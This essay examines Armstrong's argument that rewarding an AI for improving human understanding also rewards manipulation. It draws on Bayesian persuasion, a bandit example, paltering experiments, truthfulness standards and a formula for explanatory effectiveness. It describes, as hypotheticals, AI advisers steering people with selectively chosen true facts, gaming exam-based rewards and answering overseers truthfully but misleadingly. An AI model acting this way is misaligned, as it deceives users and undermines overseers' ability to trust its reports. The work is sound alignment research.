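# Rewarding an AI for Improving Human Understanding: Measurement and Manipulation

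## What is the argument that rewarding understanding rewards manipulation?

One problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, is how to let an AI advise people without letting it manipulate them. Explanation and manipulation can look much the same, because both work through the choice of what to say. One proposed way to tell them apart is to check whether the listener understands the matter better afterwards. If she does, the AI explained it to her. Developers could also use this test in training, by rewarding an AI for improving people's understanding. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that understanding is hard to measure, and that rewarding an AI for it rewards manipulation even if developers measure it correctly.

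An understanding score is any number that is meant to show how well a person understands something and that developers use, or propose to use, as a reward for an AI. For example, a patient choosing between an operation and a course of drugs might talk for half an hour with her hospital's AI adviser, which knows far more about both treatments than she does. She then answers ten questions about how likely each treatment is to work, what the side effects are and what happens if she waits. The developers use the number of right answers to train the adviser.

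A reward here is the number that training pushes an AI system to increase. The training algorithm goes through many conversations and adjusts the system so that the kinds of reply that came before high scores become more likely and the kinds that came before low scores become less likely. The result is a policy, the system's learned way of choosing what to do or say in each situation.

The hospital wants the patient to understand her choice. It can't measure her understanding directly, so it uses the quiz as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing it cares about. Suppose the quiz always includes a question on the five-year survival rate. An adviser that repeats the figure three times will tend to score better than one that mentions it once, so the setup contains an incentive to repeat it. An incentive is a feature of the training setup by which a behaviour raises the reward.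 It exists whether or not the system intends anything, so identifying one doesn't imply a motive.

### Where the question came from

Armstrong was answering a colleague in a discussion about whether one can separate defining human values from approximating them. The colleague thought it reasonable to assume that, at least in principle, there is some tolerable way to specify something like manipulation. If so, engineers could build "do not manipulate people" into an AI without first working out what people value.

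That would be convenient, because values are hard to get into a machine. People make systematic mistakes, so an AI that watches their behaviour has to work out their values and their biases at the same time. A summary by the Future of Humanity Institute describes a 2018 paper in which Armstrong and Soren Mindermann examined how much harder this makes the task; the paper's title calls the deduction an impossibility. Letting the AI learn its values by interacting with people brings another trouble, which Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had already described. An agent that acts on its current values while it is still acquiring its future ones has a reason to interfere with the acquiring. If it currently favours drugs over surgery, say, and will adopt whatever values its programmers' answers point to, it does better by its current values when the answers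 come out for drugs. (He also gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the conflict.)

A definition of manipulation would also help with corrigibility, which is roughly the property of an AI that helps its user and keeps the user in control. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as a requirement to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. This requirement depends heavily on which kinds of influence count as inappropriate.

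Armstrong had tried the idea out on a human case in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). An ageing billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews, and asks his valet for the family photo albums to help him decide. He won't have time to look through them all. A valet who puts the best pictures of one grandnephew on top clearly manipulates him, and a valet who brings a representative selection does much better. Armstrong then describes three harder versions. In the first, the billionaire claims to care only whether the grandnephews were kind, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after a little coaxing. In the second, he is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but his picture of his prime is badly flawed. In the third, he wants to give the money to charity, has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good, and asks the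 valet to educate him. Whatever the valet then stresses, whether administrative costs, animals or health, will shape the values the billionaire uses to choose.

Armstrong considered two ways of defining manipulation. The first is to forbid techniques such as tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information, which an AI could plausibly learn to recognise from examples. He thought such a list would be pointless, though, if the AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation. The second is to compare what the person comes to do, believe and value with an idealised version of what that outcome should have been. But an AI that knows the idealised version has already done almost all the work of establishing human values, which a definition of manipulation would have let engineers postpone.

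### The 2019 argument

The later argument reaches a similar conclusion, but about the person's understanding instead of the idealised outcome. It starts with two reasons Armstrong gives for why an AI would be tempted to manipulate people. The AI may need somebody to do something before it can reach its goal, which gives it a reason to influence actions. Or the goal may itself include something about people's mental states, which gives it a reason to influence those directly.

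A friendly AI would still have both reasons to manipulate people. Any reasonable friendly AI would at least want people to be happy rather than miserable, so their mental states are part of its goal. And almost any AI that is not perfectly indifferent to what people do will find some use in influencing their behavior. Armstrong therefore expects most AI designs, friendly or not, to manipulate people. A more neutral word for what he has described so far is "steering", which means choosing what to say because of the mental state it will produce, whether or not that counts as manipulation.

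If the temptation to manipulate is nearly always there, one might try to ban manipulation outright. The ban would need a definition of manipulation that doesn't also cover explanation. Here Armstrong asks readers to imagine an ideal explainer who wants to inform someone of something important.

When the hospital's adviser takes that role, it can draw on hundreds of clinical trials, but the patient has only half an hour, so it simplifies. It leaves out details that don't matter and some that arguably do, such as a small trial with an odd result. It dwells on the comparison that will make the choice clear to her and passes quickly over whatever would only confuse her. The more it knows that she doesn't, the more of this it has to do. A clever manipulator does the same things, so a reader couldn't tell from a list of the techniques in the transcript which of the two had been talking. Checking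 for false statements wouldn't be enough either, since an adviser can steer someone merely by the order in which it presents true facts.

Armstrong concludes that the only difference left seems to be whether the person ends up with a better understanding of the situation. He gets there by elimination. The explainer's techniques do not separate the two cases, truthfulness does not separate them either, and understanding is the remaining candidate. He then raises three difficulties with it:

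1. Measuring understanding is very subtle.
2. Even a correct measure, once it becomes the reward, rewards the AI for aiming at a particular set of mental states, and hence for manipulating people.
3. This departs from the standard view of manipulation, which looks at the means and not at the end result.

### What would count against each claim

Claim 1 is largely empirical, since it concerns what tests can detect. To refute it, someone would have to produce a test that people pass only if they understand, even when a capable AI prepares them for it.

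In *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017), Armstrong had himself proposed rewarding an AI when a human who has talked with it answers an exam question correctly. If the exam were short, the AI could teach to the test by having the person memorise a few meaningless answers. Armstrong therefore proposed asking a single yes-or-no question, picked at random from a list of N, where N is far too large for the person to memorise the answers and the AI doesn't know which question will be picked. Each question is about as likely to be true as false on the evidence available before the first AI learns anything new. The list also contains the negation of every question on it, so a person who always answers "no" is right exactly half the time.

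Memorising answers barely improves the expected score. Suppose the list has a billion questions and the person has memorised 1,000 answers. Each one also settles the question's negation, so the person knows 2,000 answers and guesses the rest, for an expected score of about 50.0001 per cent. To do noticeably better than chance, the person needs some process for working answers out, which Armstrong was willing to call a sort of understanding.

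Many questions that an AI can state precisely will mean nothing to a layman, so the scheme has a second AI that rephrases the question in terms the person can follow. This second AI must not know the answer, or it could pass it on, and for the same reason it neither sees nor hears the person. The exam need not follow every conversation, because a surprise test with some fixed probability would keep the incentive in place.

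A reader soon pointed out a possible flaw. The first AI could compress useful advice into a short string and have the person memorise it as a row of objects in a "memory palace", an imagined building used to aid recall. The second AI could then translate a question about proteins into a question about whether the third object has a warm colour. The person would answer correctly without learning anything about proteins. Armstrong granted that this could work but thought it brittle, because both AIs would need to know the exact sequence. He said the big unknown was whether memorised data would beat something close to real understanding on a list of a billion questions. He had claimed only that passing exams is a necessary part of understanding, so even by his account the exam is a proxy.

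Claim 2 assumes that the measure is correct, so the patient's score rises when, and only when, her understanding rises. The adviser's reward therefore depends on her mental state, and training will favour whatever produces that state. This claim about incentives follows almost directly from what a reward is. The further claim, that aiming at a mental state is manipulation, is about what the word "manipulation" means.

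Because of this, two different findings would count against claim 2. One is a training setup in which the understanding score shapes the policy, but the policy doesn't learn to choose its words for their effect on the listener's mind. The other is a convincing case of someone who aims to change another person's mental state without manipulating them, and teachers are the obvious candidates. Better exams wouldn't affect the claim, since it already assumes a perfect one. Examples of AI systems raising their scores by tricks are relevant to claim 1 and don't support claim 2.

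Claim 3 is about how people use the word "manipulation". Armstrong takes the standard view to be what we can call a means-based account, on which influence is manipulative because of how it works or what guides the influencer. His own test fits an outcome-based account, on which influence is manipulative because of the state it leaves the person in. The two accounts can disagree. *True understanding comes from passing exams* asks whether an AI should allow for people's biases, such as optimism bias, by giving them inaccurate information that leaves them with a more accurate impression. An adviser that did this would quote the patient a success rate slightly below the true one, so that she ends up expecting roughly the true one. This is an explanation if judged by its outcome, but a lie if judged by its means.

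Evidence against claim 3 could come from philosophers' accounts of manipulation, or from studies of ordinary usage, if it turned out that philosophers or ordinary speakers judge influence by its result. One could also accept the claim and treat it as a reason to look harder for a criterion based on the means of influence. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose idea of corrigibility Armstrong was discussing in *The limits of corrigibility*, suggested something like this in reply. He would ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation, and follow up with related questions. The AI would then either be behaving well or have to tell elaborate lies to keep its answers consistent, and Christiano hoped there would be no unclear cases in between. Armstrong thought this a better version of corrigibility than others he had seen, but he objected that one can easily mislead a person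 with truthful answers. For example, an AI in the valet's place could truthfully reply that it was helping the billionaire to write his will to the best of his abilities.

### Armstrong's own conclusion

Armstrong sees no boundary between manipulation and explanation, but he thinks extreme manipulation does differ from explanation, so ruling out the extreme cases can help, though he adds "Or maybe not". He suggests banning certain practices and bringing the AI's values closer to those of the people it advises. At best, these remedies would produce an AI that is very unlikely to manipulate anyone much.

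Armstrong thought that a definition of manipulation has to depend on some human values, but not all of them. He said much the same about attempts to build a low-impact AI, because which impacts count as large depends partly on what people care about. He thought that explanation could be defined, but was not confident that it could be defined in a way that excludes manipulation. His colleague was not persuaded. He had claimed only that a specification of manipulation plausibly exists, and he thought Armstrong had shown that naive attempts to write one fail, which does not show that none exists.

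## Why is telling the truth not enough to rule out manipulation?

Armstrong gave no worked example in 2019 of manipulation by true statements alone. Two examples, one from economics and one from the replies to his argument, are small enough to work through with exact numbers. In both, a speaker uses true information to steer a listener, and the listener's beliefs become more accurate.

### A prosecutor who must report everything

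*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether one person can gain by choosing what information another person gets, even if the other person is perfectly rational and knows about the choice. Its main example is a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the just verdict, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome, so he can neither lie nor hide an unfavourable result.

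If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always settles the question, she convicts 30 defendants in every 100. He does best with a test that comes out positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then test positive, so a positive result means a 50 per cent chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. (She is indifferent at exactly 50 per cent, and the model assumes she convicts. A slightly lower rate of false positives would give her a clear reason to.) The other 40 defendants test negative and are certainly innocent. The judge therefore convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

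The judge knows how the test works and that the prosecutor picked it to get convictions, and she draws the correct conclusion from each result, so nobody has fooled her. Her average belief in guilt across all 100 defendants is still 0.3, as it has to be for anyone who updates correctly on evidence. The prosecutor can't raise that average, but he can choose how her beliefs are spread around it. This helps him because the verdict is all or nothing. A negative result doesn't hurt him, since the judge would have acquitted that defendant anyway, while a positive result gets him a conviction. If she instead set a penalty in proportion to the probability of guilt, and he wanted the highest average penalty, his choice of test would make no difference. Kamenica (2019) describes Bayesian persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information to rational people who understand how that information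 is produced.

A common way to grade a probability is by its squared error, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the truth, counting guilt as 1 and innocence as 0. Before the investigation, the judge gives every defendant a probability of 0.3. Her squared error is 0.49 for each of the 30 guilty defendants and 0.09 for each of the 70 innocent ones, an average of 0.21. After the test, she is exactly right about 40 defendants and has a squared error of 0.25 on each of the other 60. Her average is then 0.15, and full disclosure would reduce it to 0.

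An understanding score based on squared error would therefore show an improvement, and the prosecutor has in fact taught the judge something. But three-fifths of the improvement comes from the 40 defendants she would have acquitted anyway. Her verdicts are also no more accurate than before. Without the test she wrongly acquits 30 guilty people, and with it she wrongly convicts 30 innocent ones, so she is right 70 per cent of the time either way. A quiz that tested only her verdicts would show no change.

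A prosecutor paid only for the judge's accuracy would instead do best by disclosing everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is optimal whenever the sender's payoff is a convex function of the receiver's beliefs, which roughly means that he does better when her beliefs are spread towards certainty. A reward for low squared error is convex in this sense.

The problem returns if the prosecutor wants convictions as well as accuracy. Suppose he earns one point for each conviction and loses $w$ points for each unit of squared error, where one unit is the error of someone who is completely certain and completely wrong. The test he would choose if he cared only about convictions earns him an average of $0.6 - 0.15w$ points per defendant, and full disclosure earns him 0.3. That test is better for him whenever $w$ is below 2, and no other test beats the better of these two options.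 Below that threshold, the penalty for error doesn't change what he does, so he runs the same test at $w = 1.9$ as he would with no penalty.

Bringing the AI's values closer to people's, as Armstrong proposes, wouldn't always make it disclose more. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that a sender can communicate less when its preferences are closer to the receiver's.

### True data about one option

The judge at least ends up with verdicts as good as the ones she started with. Armstrong was answering a colleague, who replied with an example in which true information leaves the listener worse off. The example uses a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in decision theory in which someone must work out which of a slot machine's two levers pays more.

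Suppose a player expects the left lever to pay 1 and the right lever to pay 2. In fact, the left pays 1/2 on average and the right pays 2/3. She overestimates both but ranks them correctly, so she pulls the right lever. Someone then shows her a long, genuine record of the right lever's payouts, and she learns, correctly and with high confidence, that it pays about 2/3. She has learned nothing about the left lever, so she still expects it to pay 1 and switches to it, which lowers her average payoff to 1/2.

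Her beliefs are now much more accurate. The squared errors of her two estimates added up to about 2.03 before (0.25 for the left lever and 1.78 for the right) and add up to 0.25 now. But her average payoff has dropped by a quarter, from 2/3 to 1/2. The colleague argued that doing this to someone on purpose should count as manipulation. He concluded that improving a person's understanding is probably not enough to rule manipulation out, which weakens the one criterion that Armstrong thought was left.

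The example works because the player's two mistakes had been cancelling each other out, and the informant corrected only one of them. A patient who overrates both drugs and surgery is in the same position if her adviser discusses only the disappointing results of surgery. She may then judge surgery correctly but still overrate drugs, and so choose drugs when surgery would be better.

The same example shows one way the order of true facts can matter. If the informant then shows the player the left lever's record, she learns that it pays 1/2 and goes back to the right lever. A perfectly rational listener who hears all the evidence reaches the same beliefs in any order. But if she has to choose halfway through, or the conversation runs out of time, the speaker has determined her choice by choosing the order. People also forget things and pay more attention to some parts of a conversation than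 others, which gives a speaker more ways to use order. The harm depends on whether she can reverse her choice. Someone who pulls levers all afternoon will soon notice that the left one pays less than she expected, but a patient can't undo an operation.

Developers could grade the listener's choices as well as her beliefs, and one proposal is to have the AI choose facts by their value to the listener. Grading choices would detect the manipulation in the bandit case but not in the courtroom case, where the prosecutor raises the conviction rate from 0 to 60 per cent while the share of correct verdicts stays at 70 per cent.

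### Misleading people with true statements

The judge and the player both reason correctly from what they hear. Real listeners also infer things the speaker hasn't said, and a speaker can exploit that. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define "paltering" as actively using truthful statements to create a false impression. It differs from a lie of omission because the palterer makes a statement, and from an ordinary lie because the statement is true.

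In the main negotiation experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and met face to face with a buyer, played by a trained research assistant. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and the students earned a larger bonus for a higher price. The researchers prompted the students to ask whether the buyer planned to develop the land commercially, which the buyer did. Some buyers admitted it, others lied and said they would build housing, and the palterers gave true answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

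Afterwards, 92 per cent of the sellers who had heard the truth believed that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8 per cent of those who had heard the palter and 3 per cent of those who had heard the lie. The lowest price that sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The palter lowered this price about 85 per cent as much as the lie did, and the difference between the palter and the lie was not statistically significant. Before the sellers learned the buyers' real plans, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally.

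In an online experiment by the same team, people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. When they could either tell the truth about the problem or mislead the buyer with a true statement about how smoothly the car drove, 71 per cent chose to mislead. When they could either tell the truth or lie, 55 per cent lied, even though the lie gave them a better chance of a sale. The difference probably reflects people's discomfort with lying, which there is no reason to assume an AI shares. But if developers penalise an AI for false statements and also reward it for sales, they give it an incentive to mislead buyers with true ones.

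Francesca Gino co-wrote the paltering paper, and her co-authors on many papers have since published accounts of where their data came from. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on the paltering paper say that she had no part in collecting the data for any of the experiments except a survey of executives about how often they mislead people, which has no bearing on the negotiation or the car sale. The fourth doesn't know whether she helped collect any of the data.

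Paltering is easier to detect with an understanding score than the courtroom and bandit cases are. A single question about the buyer's plans separates the sellers who heard the truth from those who heard the palter, but somebody has to think of asking it. The misled sellers would do perfectly well on a quiz about what the buyer had built in the past.

### What a truthfulness standard can do

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes the most detailed case for holding AI systems to the truth. It distinguishes narrowly truthful systems, which just avoid stating falsehoods, from broadly truthful ones, which avoid lying, avoid using true statements to mislead, are clear and informative, and are open about the limits of their knowledge. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to be broadly truthful, but they think the idea is too vague for a fair standard, so they propose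 a narrow one. Under it, developers would answer for "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

The proposal is deliberately narrow. Evaluators would judge only the statement, not the reason for making it or its effect on any particular listener. Tracing effects takes a lot of work, and it misses people who never find out that someone deceived them. The system would also nearly always be allowed to stay silent. The prosecutor, the informant at the slot machine and the paltering buyer would all pass. Evans and colleagues would judge an ambiguous statement by how listeners are likely to interpret it, which might catch some palters, but the buyer's sentence about his past projects isn't ambiguous.

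Evans and colleagues know that a truthful system could still mislead people by cherry-picking evidence, and they expect AI to get better at misleading people without breaking any fixed norm. They propose "truthfulness amplification", in which the user asks follow-up questions that a truthful system can't answer without revealing that it has misled her. She might ask whether a day of her own research would change her mind, or whether a trusted auditor would call the conversation misleading. The system could refuse to answer, but Evans and colleagues hope that most systems won't, because a refusal would look suspicious.

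Asking direct questions would help a good deal in two of the three cases. A seller who pressed the paltering buyer for a yes or no would get either the truth or a conspicuous silence. The player at the slot machine could ask whether further research would change her choice, and an informant who knew both payoffs would have to say yes. Questions would not help the judge, because she has no power to order a better test. If she asks the prosecutor whether he picked the test to get convictions, he can truthfully say yes, but she already knew that.

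Amplification is weakest on questions about the AI itself, such as "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" Evans and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators would have only indirect evidence about the answer, and often too little, without reliable tools for inspecting a system's workings. Christiano's suggestion of asking an AI what it is trying to achieve has the same weakness.

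A ban on false statements is still useful because it forbids some things that an understanding score would reward, such as understating a success rate to offset a patient's optimism. But the ban doesn't govern which tests to run, which results to mention, when to stop or what to let the listener infer. Full disclosure would have solved the problem for both the judge and the player. The hospital's adviser can't disclose everything in half an hour, and choosing what to leave out requires deciding which of the patient's beliefs matter most. The player, for example, benefited more from knowing which lever paid more than from knowing how much either one paid.

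## What is understanding, and can it be written as a formula?

The hospital needs some idea of what understanding is before it can decide what a patient most needs to understand. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, and an understanding score would measure something different under each. In *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, Cope and McBurney (2021) combined several of these accounts in one formula, which they suggest could serve as a reward signal for AI systems that explain things.

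### Accounts of understanding

A bad explanation can make people feel that they understand something. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel made this point in the 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives conspiracy theorists as an example. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A patient may leave the hospital certain that she understands her options when she doesn't, or she may understand them and still feel unsure. Developers therefore can't reliably measure understanding by asking people whether they understand.

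On another account, understanding something means having true beliefs about what it depends on, especially its causes. Someone who blames an arsonist for a house fire that faulty wiring started doesn't understand why the house burned down. A quiz about causes could test this, but people can often name the right cause without knowing much else. Bradford Skow thinks that someone who knows a strip of litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid, but has no idea how acid turns it red, doesn't understand why it changed colour. Stephen Grimm objects that requiring people to know the mechanism would rule out most everyday understanding. People chopping onions understand why their eyes are watering, and few of them could describe the chemistry. Others say that the onion-choppers do understand, though perhaps not a lot. That answer suits an understanding score best, because a score also comes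 in degrees, but it doesn't settle how many marks knowing the mechanism should earn.

Alison Hills thinks understanding also requires a kind of control over the connection between a fact and its reason. Someone can accept on a friend's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. To understand why giving is right, she has to be able to use that relation, for instance to draw further inferences. Catherine Elgin, de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld also connect understanding with abilities. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. This account suggests giving people new problems to test their understanding. The hospital could ask the patient how the comparison between surgery and drugs would change if she were ten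 years older.

Kareem Khalifa doubts that these abilities are special. He says that understanding something amounts to knowing a correct explanation of it, and that ordinary scientific testing already involves all the abilities this requires. A tester could set new problems whichever view is right, but the disagreement matters more for how an adviser should teach. Hills argues that skills are hard or impossible to pass on by telling, so if understanding is a skill, an adviser may be unable to teach it by stating the facts. Grimm replies that stating the facts is sometimes enough. If someone arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic", everyone who knows about traffic understands at once why they were late.

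How a person represents the information may also matter. A traveller who knows that trains leave every twenty minutes from six o'clock has a shorter description of the timetable than one who has memorised every line, and arguably understands it better. Cope and McBurney call this view the compression stance. They also describe an "organised-information" stance, which emphasises how people represent the information in relation to their other concepts. An exam gives only indirect evidence of either, since two people can reach the same answer from different mental representations.

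All these measures assess the person after the conversation. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding also depends on how she acquired her beliefs. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader with dyslexia who happens to misread every error in an error-filled history book as a truth. He thinks she could come to understand the subject. Duncan Pritchard disagrees because he thinks understanding has to come from a reliable source or method, and a story meant to deceive isn't one even if it happens to be true. Suppose the hospital's adviser invents a reason for surgery that happens to be the real one. On Pritchard's view, the patient doesn't understand why surgery is better for her, but a test of what she believes and can do wouldn't reveal this.

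### Does understanding have to be true?

The ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It ignores the attraction between molecules in every real gas, so strictly speaking it is false. At low pressure the attraction is slight and the law works well. Scientists call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation, and this one seems to help people understand gases.

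Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, calls idealisations "felicitous falsehoods", which diverge from the facts but are true enough for the purpose at hand. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, makes the bolder claim that scientists ought to leave some of the truth out. For example, physicists can make the virial equation for gases as precise as they like by adding terms. They still keep the simple gas law because the extra terms can hide the pattern. The terms can also mislead, because readers will assume that they matter.

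Angela Potochnik says that science needs idealisations because nature is complicated and human minds are limited. Elgin thinks this explanation undervalues idealisations. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she writes that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models to understand the patterns in how fluids behave. If Elgin is right, an adviser that leaves out a small trial with an odd result might help a patient understand her choice better, even if she had plenty of time to consider it.

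Some idealisations exaggerate. Textbook diagrams usually stretch the Earth's orbit into an obvious ellipse, although its two axes are almost equal in length. The diagram helps students learn that the orbit is elliptical, but misleads them if they take the drawn proportions literally. Similarly, an adviser that stretches a chart's axis to show a patient a small difference in survival rates relies on her not to take the drawn size of the difference literally.

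Kvanvig and others hold that understanding a subject requires true central beliefs, though the moderate version of this view allows some false beliefs about details. In Elgin's best examples, the central belief is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports her example of a seven- or eight-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes. In fact, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. But the child clearly understands human origins better than someone who thinks that humans didn't evolve. Copernicus was likewise wrong to think that the Earth moves around the sun in a circle, but his theory improved on the one it replaced.

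Linda Zagzebski holds that at least some understanding requires no true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a view would count a coherent, drug-induced delusion as understanding the events it is about. The view would also allow two people to understand a subject equally well while each denied everything the other believed. People take back claims to have understood something when they learn they were wrong, which also suggests that understanding requires truth. Elgin sets a stricter standard than Zagzebski, requiring the whole network of a person's commitments to be grounded in fact and responsive to evidence.

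There are also ways to keep both the truth requirement and the gas law. Pritchard suggests that a scientist can use the law without believing it, and so without any false beliefs. *Understanding Realism* grants that scientific models misrepresent the world but argues that scientists can use them to reach an understanding that is true. Pritchard's answer works well for physicists, who learn the law as the "ideal" gas law and know what it leaves out. But a patient told that an operation "removes the problem" may not realise that this is a simplification. The adviser would have to tell her so, and perhaps check that she had taken it in.

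The dispute matters for scoring because a test has to set how accurate an answer must be. In an invented example, 88 in 100 patients like her are alive five years after surgery and 84 in 100 after a course of drugs. The adviser tells her "about 90" and "about 85". A test that accepts only the exact figures gives her no marks, although she knows which treatment has the better survival rate and roughly by how much. A lenient test might accept anything within five points. She would pass with 90 and 85, but also with 93 and 89, which are comforting but too high, or with 84 for surgery and 88 for drugs, which puts the treatments in the wrong order.

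Adding a question about which figure is higher would help if the patient is choosing between the treatments. But if she has settled on surgery and is deciding whether to retire early, the size of the figure matters more than the ranking. So the tester has to know what she wants the figures for before deciding which errors to ignore.

### Cope and McBurney's formula

Cope and McBurney define an explanation as any sequence of observations that leaves the listener understanding the topic better than before. The definition depends only on this outcome and doesn't require the speaker to tell the truth, so even reporting an understated success rate could count as an explanation.

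Their measure combines the four stances: feeling, compression, performance and organised information. They reason that if someone says she understands a thing, can use what she knows, and can describe it concisely and accurately in terms of other things she understands, it is hard to argue that she doesn't understand it. For a person $X$ and a topic $p$, they write her understanding as

$$\kappa(X,p) = \hat{\kappa} \cdot c \cdot \phi \cdot \Upsilon_p \cdot \frac{I(z_X;p)}{K(p)}$$

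Here $z_X$ is her internal state, meaning the information in her mind, and $K(p)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of the topic. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million random digits almost certainly don't. The five factors are:

- $\hat{\kappa}$, self-report, which is 1 if she says that she understands the topic and 0 if she doesn't.
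- $c$, compression. This is the length of the shortest possible encoding of her information about the topic, divided by the length of the encoding she actually has. It equals 1 if she wastes no space.
- $\phi$, integration, which compares all her information relevant to the topic with the part that concerns nothing else. If the first is $r$ times as long as the second, the factor is $\tanh(r-1)$, a function that starts at 0 when $r = 1$ and levels off towards 1 as $r$ grows.
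- $\Upsilon_p$, use, which adds up her results on every fair test of the topic and gives simpler tests more weight.
- $I(z_X;p)/K(p)$, shared information. This is the fraction by which the shortest program for the topic shrinks if the program can draw on what is in her mind.

A fair test should require both information about the topic and the person's background knowledge. To make this precise, Cope and McBurney use AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with no knowledge, draws perfect inferences from what it observes, and makes the best possible decisions. A test is fair if AIXI gets the best possible result when it first receives both the topic information and the person's background knowledge, and scores zero when it receives only one of them or neither.

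The effectiveness of an explanation is her understanding at the end minus her understanding at the start:

$$\xi = \kappa_{\text{after}} - \kappa_{\text{before}}$$

It lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means she understands less than before. It also depends on when we measure, since a speaker can begin well and then say something confusing.

The table shows invented values for the patient's half hour. Before the conversation, her relevant information is 1.5 times as long as her topic-only information, and afterwards it is twice as long.

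| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 1 | 1 |
| Compression | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Integration | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Use in fair tests | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shared information | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.014 | 0.18 |

The explanation's effectiveness is only about 0.17, even though the patient tripled her test results, because multiplying several fractions gives a small number. If she said that she understood and scored 0.8 on each of the other four factors, her understanding would still be only 0.41.

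### Problems with the formula

Multiplication also means that a single zero makes the whole score zero. Suppose the conversation goes as in the table, except that the patient has learned enough to see how complicated her case is. When the hospital asks whether she understands it, she says no. Her score falls to 0 and the explanation's effectiveness is about −0.014, so the formula rates a good explanation as slightly harmful.

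A different patient might have read a great deal beforehand and arrive with all the "after" values in the table but no confidence. If the adviser teaches her nothing and only gets her to say that she understands, her score rises from 0 to 0.18, which is slightly more than the first patient gained from half an hour of real teaching.

By multiplying the factors, Cope and McBurney make each one necessary for understanding. The argument for combining the stances doesn't justify this, because it shows at most that someone who satisfies all of them understands the topic. De Regt's argument that understanding doesn't require the feeling of understanding counts directly against making every factor necessary. Including self-report would be less of a problem if people could reliably tell when they understood, as Zagzebski's account of understanding as transparent would suggest. But Grimm (2006), in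 *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is no more transparent than knowledge is.

Oddly, the integration factor can lower a person's score when she learns more. Suppose the patient has 1,000 bits of information relevant to the topic, of which 400 concern nothing else. The ratio is 2.5 and the factor is 0.91. She then learns another 200 bits about her operation that have no bearing on anything else she knows. The ratio drops to 2 and the factor to 0.76. Unless the other factors together rise by nearly a fifth, her score falls. If everything she knew about the topic were specific to it, the factor would be 0 and so would her score.

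Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every possible input, and AIXI is not computable either. Cope and McBurney acknowledge both points and say researchers should look for substitutes. But even with a substitute for $K$, the hospital would need to know what is in the patient's mind and how she encodes it, because compression, integration and shared information all depend on this. The hospital can't observe this directly, so in practice it would go back to asking her whether she understands and giving her a quiz.

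We also have to rely mostly on the tests to check whether her beliefs are true. Suppose the topic consists of 100 yes-or-no facts and she believes the opposite of every one. A very short program could recover the topic by reversing all her beliefs, so her shared information is close to the maximum. Compression and integration don't reveal the error either, and she will report that she understands, so only the fair tests would show that something is wrong.

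That makes the choice of tests very important, and the weighting is a worry. Each test's weight halves with every extra bit in its shortest description, so a test that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. An adviser could earn most of the credit by preparing the patient for the simplest fair tests. The 0.6 in the table is also high for these weights, since a test that takes 30 bits to describe can add at most about a billionth to the score.

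The definition of fairness also excludes some sensible tests. A candidate who knows nothing can expect half marks on Armstrong's yes-or-no exam, but under the definition a fair test must give her zero. Cope and McBurney want further study of whether their definition admits unfair tests or excludes fair ones.

They have other reservations about the framework. It assumes that someone who understands a thing can judge whether to trust it, and they suggest studying listeners with limited memory or time, or with particular biases. It also treats explanation as a cooperative game in which both sides want the listener to understand, but they note that in many real situations people have conflicting or ulterior agendas.

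The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has such an agenda. Cope and McBurney propose that it makes sense to see an agent as an explainer rather than a deceiver only if it expects its explanation to have positive effectiveness. This condition excludes someone who expects to leave the listener more confused, but not obviously the prosecutor. It concerns only whether the judge's understanding improves, and the prosecutor's test does improve it.

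### Relative to a topic, a purpose and a person

Developers might be able to repair some of these defects, for example by dropping the self-report from the formula or averaging its terms instead of multiplying them. But somebody would still have to specify the person, the purpose and the topic.

The person matters because a fair test draws on what she already knows. A question that tests a nurse's understanding of anaesthetic risk might be meaningless to a patient with no medical training, and an explanation that helps one may not help the other.

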